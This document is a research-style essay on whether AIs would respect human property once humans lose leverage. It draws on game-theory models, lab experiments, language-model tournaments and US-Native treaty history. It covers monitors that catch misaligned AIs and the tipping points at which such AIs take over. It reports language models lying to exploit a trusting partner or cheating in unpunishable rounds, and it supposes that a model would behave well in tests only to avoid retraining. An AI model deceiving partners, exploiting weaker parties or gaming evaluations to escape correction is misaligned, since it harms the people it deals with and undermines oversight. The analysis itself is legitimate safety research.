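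Selfish AIs could therefore enforce a law that protected humans, if other AIs would punish them for not doing so. This partly answers Mohseni, who argues that once humans have lost their leverage, the outcome depends on whether the AIs that enforce the law care about humans.

But the same AIs could just as easily punish only those who robbed AIs. Each could then rob humans and still keep its income from trade, so all of them might prefer that rule. Outsiders would have a selfish reason to object to robbing humans only if they took it as a sign that the robber might rob AIs too, or if ignoring it would put them in danger. The example of the hen's eggs suggests they might not.

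Dal Bó shows how unequal such a rule can be. Four people meet in random pairs each round. If both people in a pair cooperate, each gets 2, and if both cheat, each gets nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 4 and the other loses 3. One person, the "king", always cheats, and the other three, the "serfs", cooperate with everyone. If a serf ever refuses to cooperate, everyone cheats from then on. The king gets 4 a round and each serf averages only 1/3, but the arrangement is stable if δ is at least 0.9. The serfs put up with the king because refusing would lose them the other serfs' cooperation. With only one serf, the king could average at most 2.8.

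In large groups, fear of a general breakdown can also keep people honest. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, describe "contagion strategies", under which one person's cheating leads others to cheat until cooperation collapses. The chain reaction that worried Filan could therefore deter the first theft. But contagion is useful mainly when people know little about each other's past behaviour. AIs that could check who had robbed whom could keep trusting one another after a theft from humans, and fear of a collapse would then not deter them from stealing.

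### Which AIs would spread

AIs that respected human property might still lose ground to those that didn't. Assadi expects AIs' values to drift as people and AIs copy some versions and abandon others. This is partly why he wants property law as well as alignment.

Assadi thinks AI wages would make companies more careful about alignment at first, since a company could recover the money it spent on training only if its AI chose to pay it back. Without property rights, a company keeps the profit from an unsafe AI while everyone shares the risk of a revolt. Filan objected that a company able to train an AI to hand over its wages could probably train it to be safe in other ways too, which would make property rights less important. Assadi agreed that property rights would matter much less if alignment were guaranteed to last, but he didn't think it was.

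Mohseni's monitoring model shows what drift could do. If aligned AIs leave humans a share x_a of their resources, and monitors catch a misaligned AI with probability q and take a fraction σ of what it has, misaligned AIs spread if

σq < x_a.

Suppose aligned AIs give up a quarter of their resources each round (x_a = 0.25), while misaligned AIs go unmonitored and keep everything. If all AIs reinvest what they keep at the same rate, misaligned AIs that start with 1% of resources overtake the aligned ones after about 16 rounds. Even without courts, developers could penalize misaligned AIs by retiring them, and customers could stop using them.

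If the monitors come from the same population, the share they catch starts at q₀, when nearly all AIs are aligned, and falls in proportion as fewer AIs are. There is then a tipping point,

z† = 1 − x_a / (σq₀).

Misaligned AIs die out if they start below this share of the population and take over if they start above it. The earlier monitoring example, with a tipping point of 44%, had q₀ = 0.9 and σ = 0.5. The table keeps σ at 0.5 and varies the other two numbers.

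| Share aligned AIs leave to humans (x_a) | Tipping point if monitors catch 90% | Tipping point if monitors catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 96% | 93% |
| 0.10 | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 44% | 17% |
| 0.40 | 11% | none: misaligned AIs always spread |

A small human share is again easier to protect than a large one. But more capable AIs may be better at avoiding detection, which would lower the tipping point. Mohseni also adds selection to the earlier path, along which AI capability and independence rise and monitoring gets worse. The average human payoff falls below the pre-AI baseline 75% of the way along this path if the mix of AIs stays fixed, but only 29% of the way if selection is fast.

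Mohseni's aligned AIs leave resources to humans because they care about humans, whereas Assadi's leave human property alone because they fear setting a precedent for taking their own. An AI willing to risk punishment for robbing humans could outgrow either kind unless the expected penalty was at least as large as the gain. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they monitor, which would be hard if only AIs could understand what other AIs were doing.

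## Experiments with people who have unequal power

In most of the models so far, players work out and choose their best reply. Economists have tested how far people do this by having volunteers, usually students, play such games anonymously for money. The results show how much the prospect of future dealings restrains people, and how much restraint remains when the other side can barely retaliate.

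### When people expect another round

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played the prisoner's dilemma. In the repeated games, a random draw after each round decided whether the same pair would play again, so the chance of another round acted as the discount factor. People played several of these games in a row, which gave them time to learn.

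To compare experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette rescaled each one's payoffs so that mutual cheating gives each player 0 and mutual cooperation gives each 1. The table shows their estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round when cheating a cooperator gives the cheater 1.5 and the cooperator −0.5.

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
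| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to the chance of another round. With practice, they learn to cooperate if they expect a long game and to cheat if they expect a short one.

With these payoffs, the grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least one third. Across all the experiments, 49% of people cooperated at the start of their seventh game when the chance of another round was above the threshold for their payoffs, and 14% did when it was below. The folk theorem therefore predicts fairly well where cooperation will be rare, but about half of people did not cooperate even where the theorem allows it.

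One reason is that people can't be sure their partner will cooperate. In one experiment, the payoff was 1.5 for cheating a cooperator and −3.5 for being cheated. The chance of another round was 87.5%, far above the threshold of one third, but only about a third of people cooperated at the start of their seventh game. In another experiment with the same chance of another round, the payoff was 1.33 for cheating and only −0.33 for being cheated, and 86% cooperated.

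The threshold for the grim trigger ignores what a player loses by trusting a cheater. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore also apply the stricter test of risk dominance, for a partner who is equally likely to play the grim trigger or always cheat. It requires

δ ≥ (g + ℓ) / (1 + g + ℓ),

where g is the extra gain from cheating a cooperator and ℓ is the loss from being cheated, both on the common scale. For the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, this raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. Even when games passed this test, only 56% of people cooperated at the start of their seventh game. Cooperation was high only when games passed it comfortably. This matters for humans dealing with a powerful AI, because the weaker side may lose far more by trusting a cheater.

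Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* found that people cooperated more when a game ended at random than when they knew the number of rounds, even though both kinds of game had the same expected length. A later experiment on contributions to a shared fund found no such difference in how much people gave overall.

### How much harm a punishment does

In *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, Nikiforakis and Normann (2005) varied how much people could hurt a cheater. They put 120 people in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. In each round, everyone got 20 units and chose how many to put into a shared fund. Every unit in the fund paid 0.4 to each of the four members, so the group gained from each unit contributed, but the contributor lost 0.6.

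In most groups, members then saw what the others had contributed and could pay to punish them. Each unit spent on punishment took between 1 and 4 units from the target, depending on the group.

| Harm done by each unit spent | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributed nothing in the last two rounds | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment allowed | 4.7 | 79% | 22.8 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 40% | 22.3 |
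| 2 | 11.8 | 23% | 23.9 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 2% | 26.2 |
| 4 | 17.0 | 6% | 28.1 |

Someone who contributes nothing earns 12 units more than if they had contributed all 20. The others must spend 12 units on punishment to cancel that gain if each unit does 1 unit of harm, but only 3 if each does 4. When each unit did only 1 unit of harm, contributions fell over the ten rounds and groups earned slightly less than those that couldn't punish. Contributions rose over time only when each unit did at least 3 units of harm.

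Everyone knew which round was the last, so selfish players would never have punished anyone. But in each version with punishment, between two and nine of the 24 people paid to punish someone in the last round. This willingness to punish at a loss makes human threats more believable than the theory suggests. People would presumably be willing to punish an AI at a loss too, but that would help them little if the AI became so strong that their punishments barely hurt it.

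### When one side can punish harder

Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010), in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, used a similar game but let one member of each group punish more effectively than the other three. They saw reasons to expect either more or less cooperation, since a strong player might enforce cooperation alone but would also have less to fear from the others. Unequal groups cooperated as much as equal groups with the same average power to punish. The strong players contributed about as much as the weak ones, punished more and earned more.

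Those strong players still faced three people who could punish them. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) studied pairs instead. In the experiment, 120 people played a prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds without being told when it would end. Mutual cooperation paid each player 1, mutual cheating paid 0, and if only one cheated, the cheater got 3 and the other lost 2. After each round, either player could spend 1 unit to punish the other, who lost 4 units if the punisher was strong and 1 if the punisher was weak. Everyone played once with an equal partner and once with an unequal one.

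| | Cooperated with a weak partner | Cooperated with a strong partner |
|---|---|---|
| Weak players | 70% | 77% |
| Strong players | 78% | 84% |

Both strong and weak players cooperated more with a strong partner, but only by 6 or 7 percentage points. Weak players could still stop cooperating, which left a cheating partner with 0 instead of the 1 from mutual cooperation. This ability seems to have mattered more than the punishments. People who had just cheated went back to cooperating 48% of the time if their partner had cooperated and 10% of the time if the partner had cheated too. Punishing them as well did not help, and between two strong players it made matters worse.

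Players could also sit out a round. Weak players did this in 19% of rounds with a strong partner, whereas strong players did it in 4% of rounds with a weak one.

*Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2016) was a follow-up with another 120 people. It let players choose how much to cooperate and raised the harm done by strong players to 6 units. Both strong and weak players again cooperated more with a strong partner, and punishment by strong players again failed to increase cooperation.

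### When only one side can punish

Nikiforakis, Oechssler and Shah (2012), in *Hierarchy, Coercion, and Exploitation*, took away the weaker side's power to punish. They paired 80 people as "senior" and "junior" workers for ten rounds. The junior chose an effort level from 0 to 10. At zero effort the senior got 12 and the junior 24, and each step of effort moved 2 units from the junior to the senior, so an effort of 3 gave both 18. The senior suggested an effort level before the junior chose, and afterwards could spend 1 unit to take 5 from the junior, who could resist only by working less.

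When juniors could see what the seniors earned, the seniors asked for an average effort of 4.7 but got 3.0, almost exactly the equal split. Fifteen of the 20 seniors punished at least once, but punishing a junior did not raise that junior's effort in the next round. The juniors could refuse to do more because the seniors needed their effort and could not force them to work.

Other juniors knew that their effort helped the senior but not by how much. Their seniors asked for an effort of 6.4 and got 3.6. These seniors also punished more, and their juniors ended up with 12.4 a round, compared with 15.5 for juniors who could see both sides' earnings. In a questionnaire afterwards, seniors rated asking for an effort of 5 as more acceptable when the junior couldn't see that it was unequal. People dealing with a more capable AI might likewise find it hard to tell how much it gained from them.

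### When the victim can only destroy

An AI that didn't need human work might still want human property, and people's only defense might be to destroy that property before the AI took it. Bosman and van Winden (2000) tested a small version of this in *The Behavioral Impact of Emotions in a Power-to-Take Game*. Their 78 subjects first spent half an hour earning up to 15 guilders each, then played in pairs. One person, the taker, chose what share of the other's earnings to take. The other person could then destroy any part of those earnings before the taker collected, but couldn't touch the taker's money. Each pair played only once.

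A victim who cared only about money would destroy nothing unless the taker took everything. If the taker claims 70%, destroying 10 guilders costs the victim 3 guilders and the taker 7, and revenge costs the victim less as the taker claims a larger share.

| Share the taker chose | Pairs | Victims who destroyed income | Average share the taker actually got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or less | 14 | 0 | 32% |
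| 65–67% | 6 | 0 | 65% |
| 70% | 11 | 3 | 55% |
| 75% or more | 8 | 5 | 31% |

Of the eight victims who destroyed anything, seven destroyed everything or nearly everything. Bosman and van Winden found that irritation and contempt drove victims to destroy. Because of this destruction, takers who took more than 70% did worse on average than those who took about two thirds, although the numbers are small.

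This is encouraging for proposals such as the "dead hand" system, because the threat worked without any future rounds and without the victims gaining anything by carrying it out. But the threat protected little of the victims' earnings. None of the 20 victims who faced a loss of two thirds or less resisted, so a taker could have safely taken most of what a victim had earned.

### When the recipient can do nothing

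Three of the 39 takers took nothing, which suggests that some of the restraint came from kindness or a sense of fairness. The dictator game measures this more directly. One person divides a sum of money, and the other has to accept the result. In a 2011 review of more than a hundred papers, Christoph Engel found that dictators gave away 28% on average, although more than a third gave nothing.

Some of this generosity depends on the setting. Bosman and van Winden cite a 1994 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues in which dictators behaved more greedily when even the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what. Nikiforakis, Oechssler and Shah cite another experiment in which dictators gave significantly more if the recipient could ask for an amount. In 2007 John List showed that far fewer dictators gave anything once they could also take money from the other person. An AI that could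 take human property would be in the position of List's dictators, so the average of 28% probably overstates how much even a human in that position would leave the other person.

### What carries over to AI

The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that people cooperated more when they expected more rounds and when cheating exposed them to more harm. An AI that was good at pursuing its goals would have at least as much reason to respond to these incentives, and might follow the theoretical thresholds more closely than people do. It would then be more reliable while humans had leverage, but more dangerous once they lost it. Students in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, after all, fought more often when they expected more rounds, because the winner of a fight no longer had to face the loser.

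People also needed practice before the chance of another round made much difference to how they played. Nobody gets to practise handing power to a superhuman AI, so the mistakes people made in their first games may predict their behaviour better than how they played in the fifteenth. An AI might need less practice if it could work out the consequences in advance.

Human fairness is a much weaker basis for predicting how a powerful AI would behave. The strong players in these experiments were people, many of whom dislike exploiting others or being seen to do so. AIs that learn from human writing may pick up similar attitudes, but a misaligned AI might have none. Experiments with AI models can test whether they act on such attitudes. It is easier to predict how the humans would behave, since people would probably still refuse insulting terms and punish unfair treatment even when doing so left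 them worse off.

No laboratory experiment comes close to reproducing the difference in power between humans and a far more capable AI. In Bone and colleagues' study, the strongest players did six times as much harm per unit as the weak ones, but the weak players could still refuse to cooperate or sit out a round. Experimenters also enforced the rules, so takers could not stop victims from destroying income, and seniors could not replace juniors with machines.

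## Experiments with AI models in repeated games

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play the same games as the students. Researchers describe the rules and the earlier rounds in text, and the model replies with its choice. Researchers can shorten the game or weaken the partner to see whether the model still cooperates.

### What talking to the AI changed

In *Playing Against the Machine*, which ran in 2026, 180 people each played seven games against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and another 54 played against one another. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, well above the grim-trigger threshold of 35%, so steady cooperation was possible in theory but not guaranteed.

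| Partner | Chat | How often people cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI | None | 49% |
| AI | Once, before each game | 84% |
| AI | Before every round | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | 76% |

One conversation accounted for nearly all the difference in cooperation, by changing how people played. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in about 90% of games or more, with or without chat. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the person cheated first in almost all of those.

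The experimenters also estimated which strategies people were using. Without chat, about 40% always cheated and about 40% played the grim trigger. After a single chat, 56% played the grim trigger and hardly anyone always cheated. When people could chat before every round, 40% always cooperated with the AI, compared with 15% of those facing another person. Tit for tat, the most common strategy against a person, disappeared against the AI. These estimates are rough, because the cooperative strategies look the same until someone cheats, and fewer than one in six rounds in the AI chat games came after any cheating.

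People who always cooperate give a selfish partner no reason to cooperate. GPT-5.2 rarely took advantage of such people, but it had no guarantee that they would keep cooperating if it didn't. The players could also harm each other equally, so the experiment didn't test how the model would treat someone weaker.

### When the future shrinks

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments between language models and classic strategies such as tit for tat. They used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with which grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 50%. They told the models the chance of another round and asked them to maximise their scores.

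| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88% |
| 75% | 77% | 87% |
| 25% | 2% | 96% |

Google's Gemini model stopped cooperating when the chance of another round fell below the threshold, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and successful players multiplied between its five phases. In the tournament with the shortest games, GPT-4o mini died out after two phases, and by the end Gemini faced only copies of itself and a strategy that opens by cheating. Those opponents probably explain part of Gemini's drop in cooperation.

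Other results are mixed. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies models that can gossip about one another and decide whether to help others at their own expense. Most helped more as the discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and then 0.99. The effect was clearest in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no such effect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when they varied the chance of another round between 70% and 90%. But the grim-trigger threshold for their payoffs was 50%, so cooperation was a possible equilibrium throughout. Their main experiments covered four games and six model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They rescaled payoffs so that 0 meant everyone cheating and 100 meant everyone cooperating.

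| Setting | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| One round only | 7 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59 |
| New partner each round, with a record of past behaviour | 23 to 32 |
| Binding contracts to pay each other | 80 |

All the newer models cheated almost every time in one-round games. The strong result for contracts fits Salib and Goldstein's argument for letting AIs make contracts, although in this experiment the software enforced every contract and no model could overpower it.

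*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, March 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the play of such agents eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The agents must learn from what the others do, and must initially give some probability to the way the others actually play. Instead of calculating a perfect reply, each agent can pick a guess about the others' strategy, choosing likelier guesses more often, and plan the best response to that guess.

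Planning ahead matters because, as Kang shows, agents who look only one round ahead settle into an equilibrium of the one-round game. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual cheating. Simulations of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, playing against itself in five games supported the predictions. But the theorem guarantees only a stable outcome, which may not be a cooperative one. If humans had lost their leverage, the equilibrium could leave them with almost nothing.

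### Partners who cannot retaliate

The last round of a game with a known end is the simplest case, because nobody can punish cheating in that round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including ten-round games like the prisoner's dilemma. People typically cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round of such games.

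| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | at least 99% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | under 3% | under 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and then always cheated. Claude cooperated in most final rounds, and its written reasoning mentioned fairness and mutual benefit. Affonso suggests Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that it didn't reason backward from the end.

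Results in these tests depend heavily on the wording of the instructions. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 89–95% through 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The models had not been told that the game could last no more than 15 rounds. If they had known this, their cooperation would conflict with the theory.

A partner who never retaliates is a harder test of cooperation, because the model can cheat unpunished in every round. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, play 250 games of 30 rounds against five kinds of partner. They told the model only that the game would probably continue. In one game against a partner that always cooperated, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then cheated in the remaining 23.

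Das and Dube also stopped the model after each sentence of its reasoning and asked what kind of partner it faced and what it would do. In a typical case, it worked out that its partner always cooperated and, a few sentences later, decided to cheat. Against tit for tat, it tended to cooperate when it recognised the strategy, but it often mistook the partner for one that always cheated. The expectation of future rounds thus protected only partners who would punish cheating, and only when the model recognised that they would.

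In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one player more power than the rest. Four copies of a model shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each player earned a third of what it took, plus a quarter of what everyone left. The remainder then doubled, up to a maximum of $120, but the game ended if less than $12 was left. In one version, a "boss" chose after seeing what the other three had taken. In another, a "king" also chose last and could take everything that was left.

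Even a selfish king earns more by taking little at first. Suppose the others take $45 between them. If the king takes the remaining $75, he earns 25 and the game ends, but if he takes only $15, he earns 20 and the pool is full again in the next round. His best plan is to take little for 11 rounds and everything in the twelfth, much as Olson's stationary bandit taxes people for as long as he expects to stay.

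| Model | Rounds the pool lasted among equals | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| o3 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.0 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 |

In some of Borah's runs, GPT-4o and o3 kings took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one. Most other kings behaved worse than self-interest required. A GPT-5 king and its three subjects together earned 185 on average, less than the 231 that each player earned among equals. Yet in a separate quiz, the six models in the table recognised that moderate taking would earn more over several rounds at least 92% of the time. An AI might therefore ruin a profitable relationship even if it could explain why it shouldn't. Each average covers only five runs, and all the models are now well behind the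 best.

Models can also exploit a partner who is merely more trusting. *When Agents Lie* (2026) includes a game in which each diner can order a cheap or an expensive meal. Claude models in the majority announced that they would order the cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one, while a lone Llama model believed them. The Llama model earned 0.02 a round, compared with 2.62 for the Claude models. The gap was much smaller in the other games, so the result depends heavily on the rules.

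No published experiment appears to combine the conditions that matter most here: a model that can permanently take everything from its partner, a partner who can't retaliate and has nothing more to offer, and many rounds still to come. Borah's king comes closest, but emptying the pool also ends the king's own income.

A better test could use the deal described earlier, which gives the AI 4 a round, while taking everything gives it 10 once. The experimenter would vary what the AI gets in each round after it takes everything. If another round is likely enough, a model that maximizes only its own payoff should keep the deal while that amount is small, but break it once the amount reaches 4. A model that cared enough about its partner would keep the deal in every case.

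### Calculation, imitation or training

A model might cooperate because it calculates that cheating would leave it worse off in the long run. It might instead be imitating the people whose writing it learned from, or be agreeable because its developer trained it to give helpful and considerate answers. Cooperation based on calculation does not protect humans once they lose their leverage, but a trained concern for others might.

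Changing the chance of another round can show whether a model cooperates out of calculation or simple agreeableness, but only if the chance crosses the threshold. A calculating model should cooperate much less once the chance falls below the threshold, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, while a model that is simply agreeable should not change. A calculating model should also respond to payoffs, and all the models in *FAIRGAME* (2025) cheated more when the payoffs were harsher.

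Changing partners is a good test of whether a model imitates people. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% of the time when their partners kept changing, so a model that copied them should show a similar fall. But Qwen always cooperated in both settings, Gemma's cooperation fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. These models seem neither to have copied people closely nor to have calculated well.

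Another design compares how a model splits money when the other player can refuse the offer and when they can't. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes both versions, each with $100 to divide. If a model offers less when the other player can't refuse, some of its generosity in the other version was a response to the risk of refusal. But people also offer less in that case, so the model could be imitating them.

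Comparing developers gives the best evidence that training affects how much models cooperate. Affonso found cooperation rates ranging from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the developer predicted a model's rate better than its size or reasoning ability did. The models were much more alike in games of competition and coordination. Since the models learn from broadly similar text, imitation alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference in cooperation.

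Calculation seems to explain much of what newer models do when told to score points. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), the newer models cheated almost every time in an ordinary one-round prisoner's dilemma. Six of them switched to full cooperation once they were told that their partner was similar enough to them, usually 60–80% similar. Cooperating makes sense if a similar partner is likely to make the same choice, because both then get the reward for cooperating.

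Tewolde and colleagues likewise found that models usually justified their choices by their own gain. But like Payne and Alloui-Cros, they had told the models to maximise their own points, so both studies partly measure how well models follow instructions. A model's written reasons may also differ from what drives its choice. Das and Dube partly addressed this by deleting sentences from the reasoning and measuring how much the rest changed.

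### Models that humans can still switch off

Cooperation in these games is weak evidence of how an AI that humans can't control would behave. The models play for points, and their developers can retrain or replace them whatever happens in the game. If avoiding this served a model's goals, it would have reason to cooperate in any test it recognised, and the prisoner's dilemma is easy to recognise. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models played it better than the other games in the study partly because it appeared so often in their training data.

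A good record can be misleading. Gemini 3 Pro would have seemed fairly cooperative to anyone who watched only the first nine rounds. Affonso could observe the tenth because it was harmless and easy to repeat, but nobody could safely repeat a real takeover to find out how a model behaves in one.

Bad behaviour is somewhat more informative. If a model exploits a harmless partner while humans can still punish it, we have little reason to expect it to treat people better once they can't. Even this inference depends on the model's instructions, since a model told to score as many points as possible may behave differently when it controls a real person's property.

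Results for one model are also a poor guide to its successors. Affonso found that the cooperation rate fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's smallest models, but rose from 8% to 57% among Google's Flash models. An AI powerful enough to ignore humans would be trained later still, perhaps partly by other AIs.

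## Treaties between settler states and indigenous nations

Between 1778 and 1868 the United States ratified about 368 treaties with Native nations, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*. Many of these nations could have hurt the United States badly at the start of that period, but few could by the end. No experimenter could follow such a shift in power for a century, and the treaties are the closest historical test of whether written promises and long dealings restrain a party that no longer fears the other. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observe that people didn't respect the property of other cultures until fairly recently. Assadi thinks the worst American breaches were mistakes even in terms of American self-interest.

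### Buying land and fighting for it

The early United States had good reasons to buy land instead of seizing it. It was in debt, had almost no army, and feared that Native nations would side with Britain or Spain. Thomas Jefferson warned in 1792 that a war started by a few intruders on Indian land would cost everyone else "a thousand times their value in taxes."

In Anderson and McChesney's model (*Raid or Trade?*, 1994), settlers who want land negotiate for it while fighting is expensive and take it by force once fighting becomes cheap. The journalist John Tierney, quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, summarises their counts of treaties and battles. Treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the army grew in the Civil War, battles rose sharply and treaties stopped. A summary by the International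 Center for Law & Economics, also called *Raid or Trade?*, puts the end of the mostly peaceful period at about 1830.

A shift in power alone doesn't explain the fighting, since a weakening nation could have accepted a lower price for its land. Anderson and McChesney therefore look for what stopped the two sides from agreeing. One possibility is unclear ownership. Shawn Regan explains in The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* that eastern nations farmed land their neighbours recognised as theirs, while the Plains nations followed the bison, which made it harder to settle who could sell what.

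Their other explanation is the standing army. Settlers who had to fight for themselves, or rely on a local militia, had a strong reason to buy land peacefully. A professional army moved the cost of fighting to taxpayers, and its officers could win promotion in a war. Suppose settlers value some land at 100 and have an 80% chance of taking it in a war that would cost them 60. They expect to gain 20 from fighting, so they would pay up to 80 for the land instead. The nation living there values the land at 200, has a 20% chance of keeping it in a war, and would bear war costs of 5, so it expects 35 from fighting. Any price between 35 and 80 suits both sides. If taxpayers now cover 50 of the settlers' 60, the settlers expect 70 from fighting and will pay no more than 30. No price suits both sides anymore, even though the total cost of the war is the same.

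A conflict with humans could likewise benefit the AIs that got the land, even if it cost AIs as a whole more than buying the land would have.

The dates only partly support the explanation that a standing army made treaties worse for Native nations. Tierney dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s and Regan to the years after the Civil War, but treaty terms had already worsened by then. The frontier also reached different peoples in each period, so a simple count can't separate the effect of the army from the effect of less settled ownership.

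### How the price fell without a battle

Most of the coercion used to take indigenous land happened outside battle. Kades, in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000), accepts that the United States took little land by direct force, but argues that it used a range of methods between force and free exchange, choosing whichever cost least. He thinks Europeans would have been more brutal, or more humane, if that had cost less.

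Law provided one of the cheapest ways to acquire Native land. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court held that only the federal government could acquire it. Settlers and land companies could no longer bid against one another, so the price stayed low. Other laws encouraged compact settlement along the frontier, where settlers spread disease and killed off the game. Native nations that could no longer feed themselves by hunting had less reason to keep their hunting grounds.

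*Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) models settlers who can use violence before they bargain. Settlers first choose how much violence to use, the indigenous group chooses how much to resist, and then the settlers make an offer. If the group refuses, the two sides fight for the land. Early violence lets the settlers offer less later. Suppose that refusing an offer and fighting is worth 40 to a nation. If settlers first destroy enough crops and game to cut this to 10, the nation will accept an offer of 11 instead of 41. Because the nation signs without a battle, anyone counting treaties and battles would record this as peaceful trade.

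Spirling compared the wording of about 600 agreements made between 1784 and 1911 and placed each on a scale from less to more harsh, as he describes in a summary of his research, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014). He found that the terms became harsher in the 1820s, as American power grew. They changed little in 1871, which historians had often treated as the turning point because Congress then ended formal treaty-making and gave the House of Representatives more say. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, a master's thesis supervised by Anderson, likewise concludes that the government used its military strength to pay less for land.

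The bargaining models predict that a side losing leverage will get worse terms in new treaties, which can happen without a broken promise. In 1851 the Santee Sioux in Minnesota sold 24 million acres for $1.41 million, according to the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a polemical essay against federal policy. That is about 6 cents an acre, when the government's minimum price for public land was $1.25 an acre. But the United States also broke treaties it had already signed.

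### The Cherokee

In the Treaty of Hopewell (1785), the United States agreed that the Cherokee could punish Americans who settled on their land and refused to leave. In the Treaty of Holston (1791), it "solemnly" guaranteed the Cherokee all the land they hadn't given up. The Cherokee had some power to enforce these promises. One group, the Chickamauga, fought American settlers until 1794, partly with Spanish weapons.

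That outside support soon disappeared. Spain made peace with the United States in 1795 and agreed to give up Florida in 1819. Britain stopped backing Native resistance in the region after the War of 1812, in which many Cherokee fought on the American side under Andrew Jackson. In 1802, the federal government had promised Georgia that it would buy the remaining Native land there as soon as it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. It could keep both this promise and its treaty guarantee of Cherokee land only if the Cherokee were willing to sell.

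In the early 1820s the Cherokee council decided to sell no more land. The nation adopted a written constitution in 1827, and prospectors found gold on its land soon afterwards. Georgia then declared that state law applied there. In 1830 President Jackson signed the Indian Removal Act, which authorised him to exchange land west of the Mississippi for Native land in the east. The House had passed it by 102 votes to 97.

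The Cherokee challenged Georgia's laws in court, and in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) the Supreme Court ruled that those laws had no force in Cherokee territory. *Indian Canon Originalism* explains that Chief Justice John Marshall interpreted the Treaty of Hopewell as its Cherokee signers would have understood it, because they couldn't read the English text. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Jackson did nothing to enforce it.

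In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed the Treaty of New Echota without authority from their government. The treaty exchanged the nation's eastern land for $5 million and territory in what is now Oklahoma. More than 15,000 Cherokee signed a petition against it, but the Senate approved the treaty with one vote more than required. In 1838 about 7,000 soldiers and militiamen began rounding up the Cherokee and forcing them west. The usual estimate is that about 4,000 died.

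The order of events supports the view that the breach followed the loss of leverage. The United States kept its guarantee to the Cherokee reasonably well while war was dangerous and abandoned it when they had no allies left. But at least 15 years passed between the loss of their allies and their removal, and the Removal Act would have failed in the House if three of its supporters had voted against it. The Cherokee's weakness made removal possible, but cotton, gold and Jackson's election helped bring it about.

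### What removal cost the United States

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that removal departed from a better policy. Jefferson had wanted Native people to give up hunting for modern farming, which needed far less land, so that the United States could acquire the rest without harming them. Assadi says this was working well for the Cherokee until Jackson abandoned it, because of racism and because the government lacked the police to keep white intruders off Cherokee land. He thinks the decision hurt Americans considerably, since other nations trusted American offers less and the later wars became worse.

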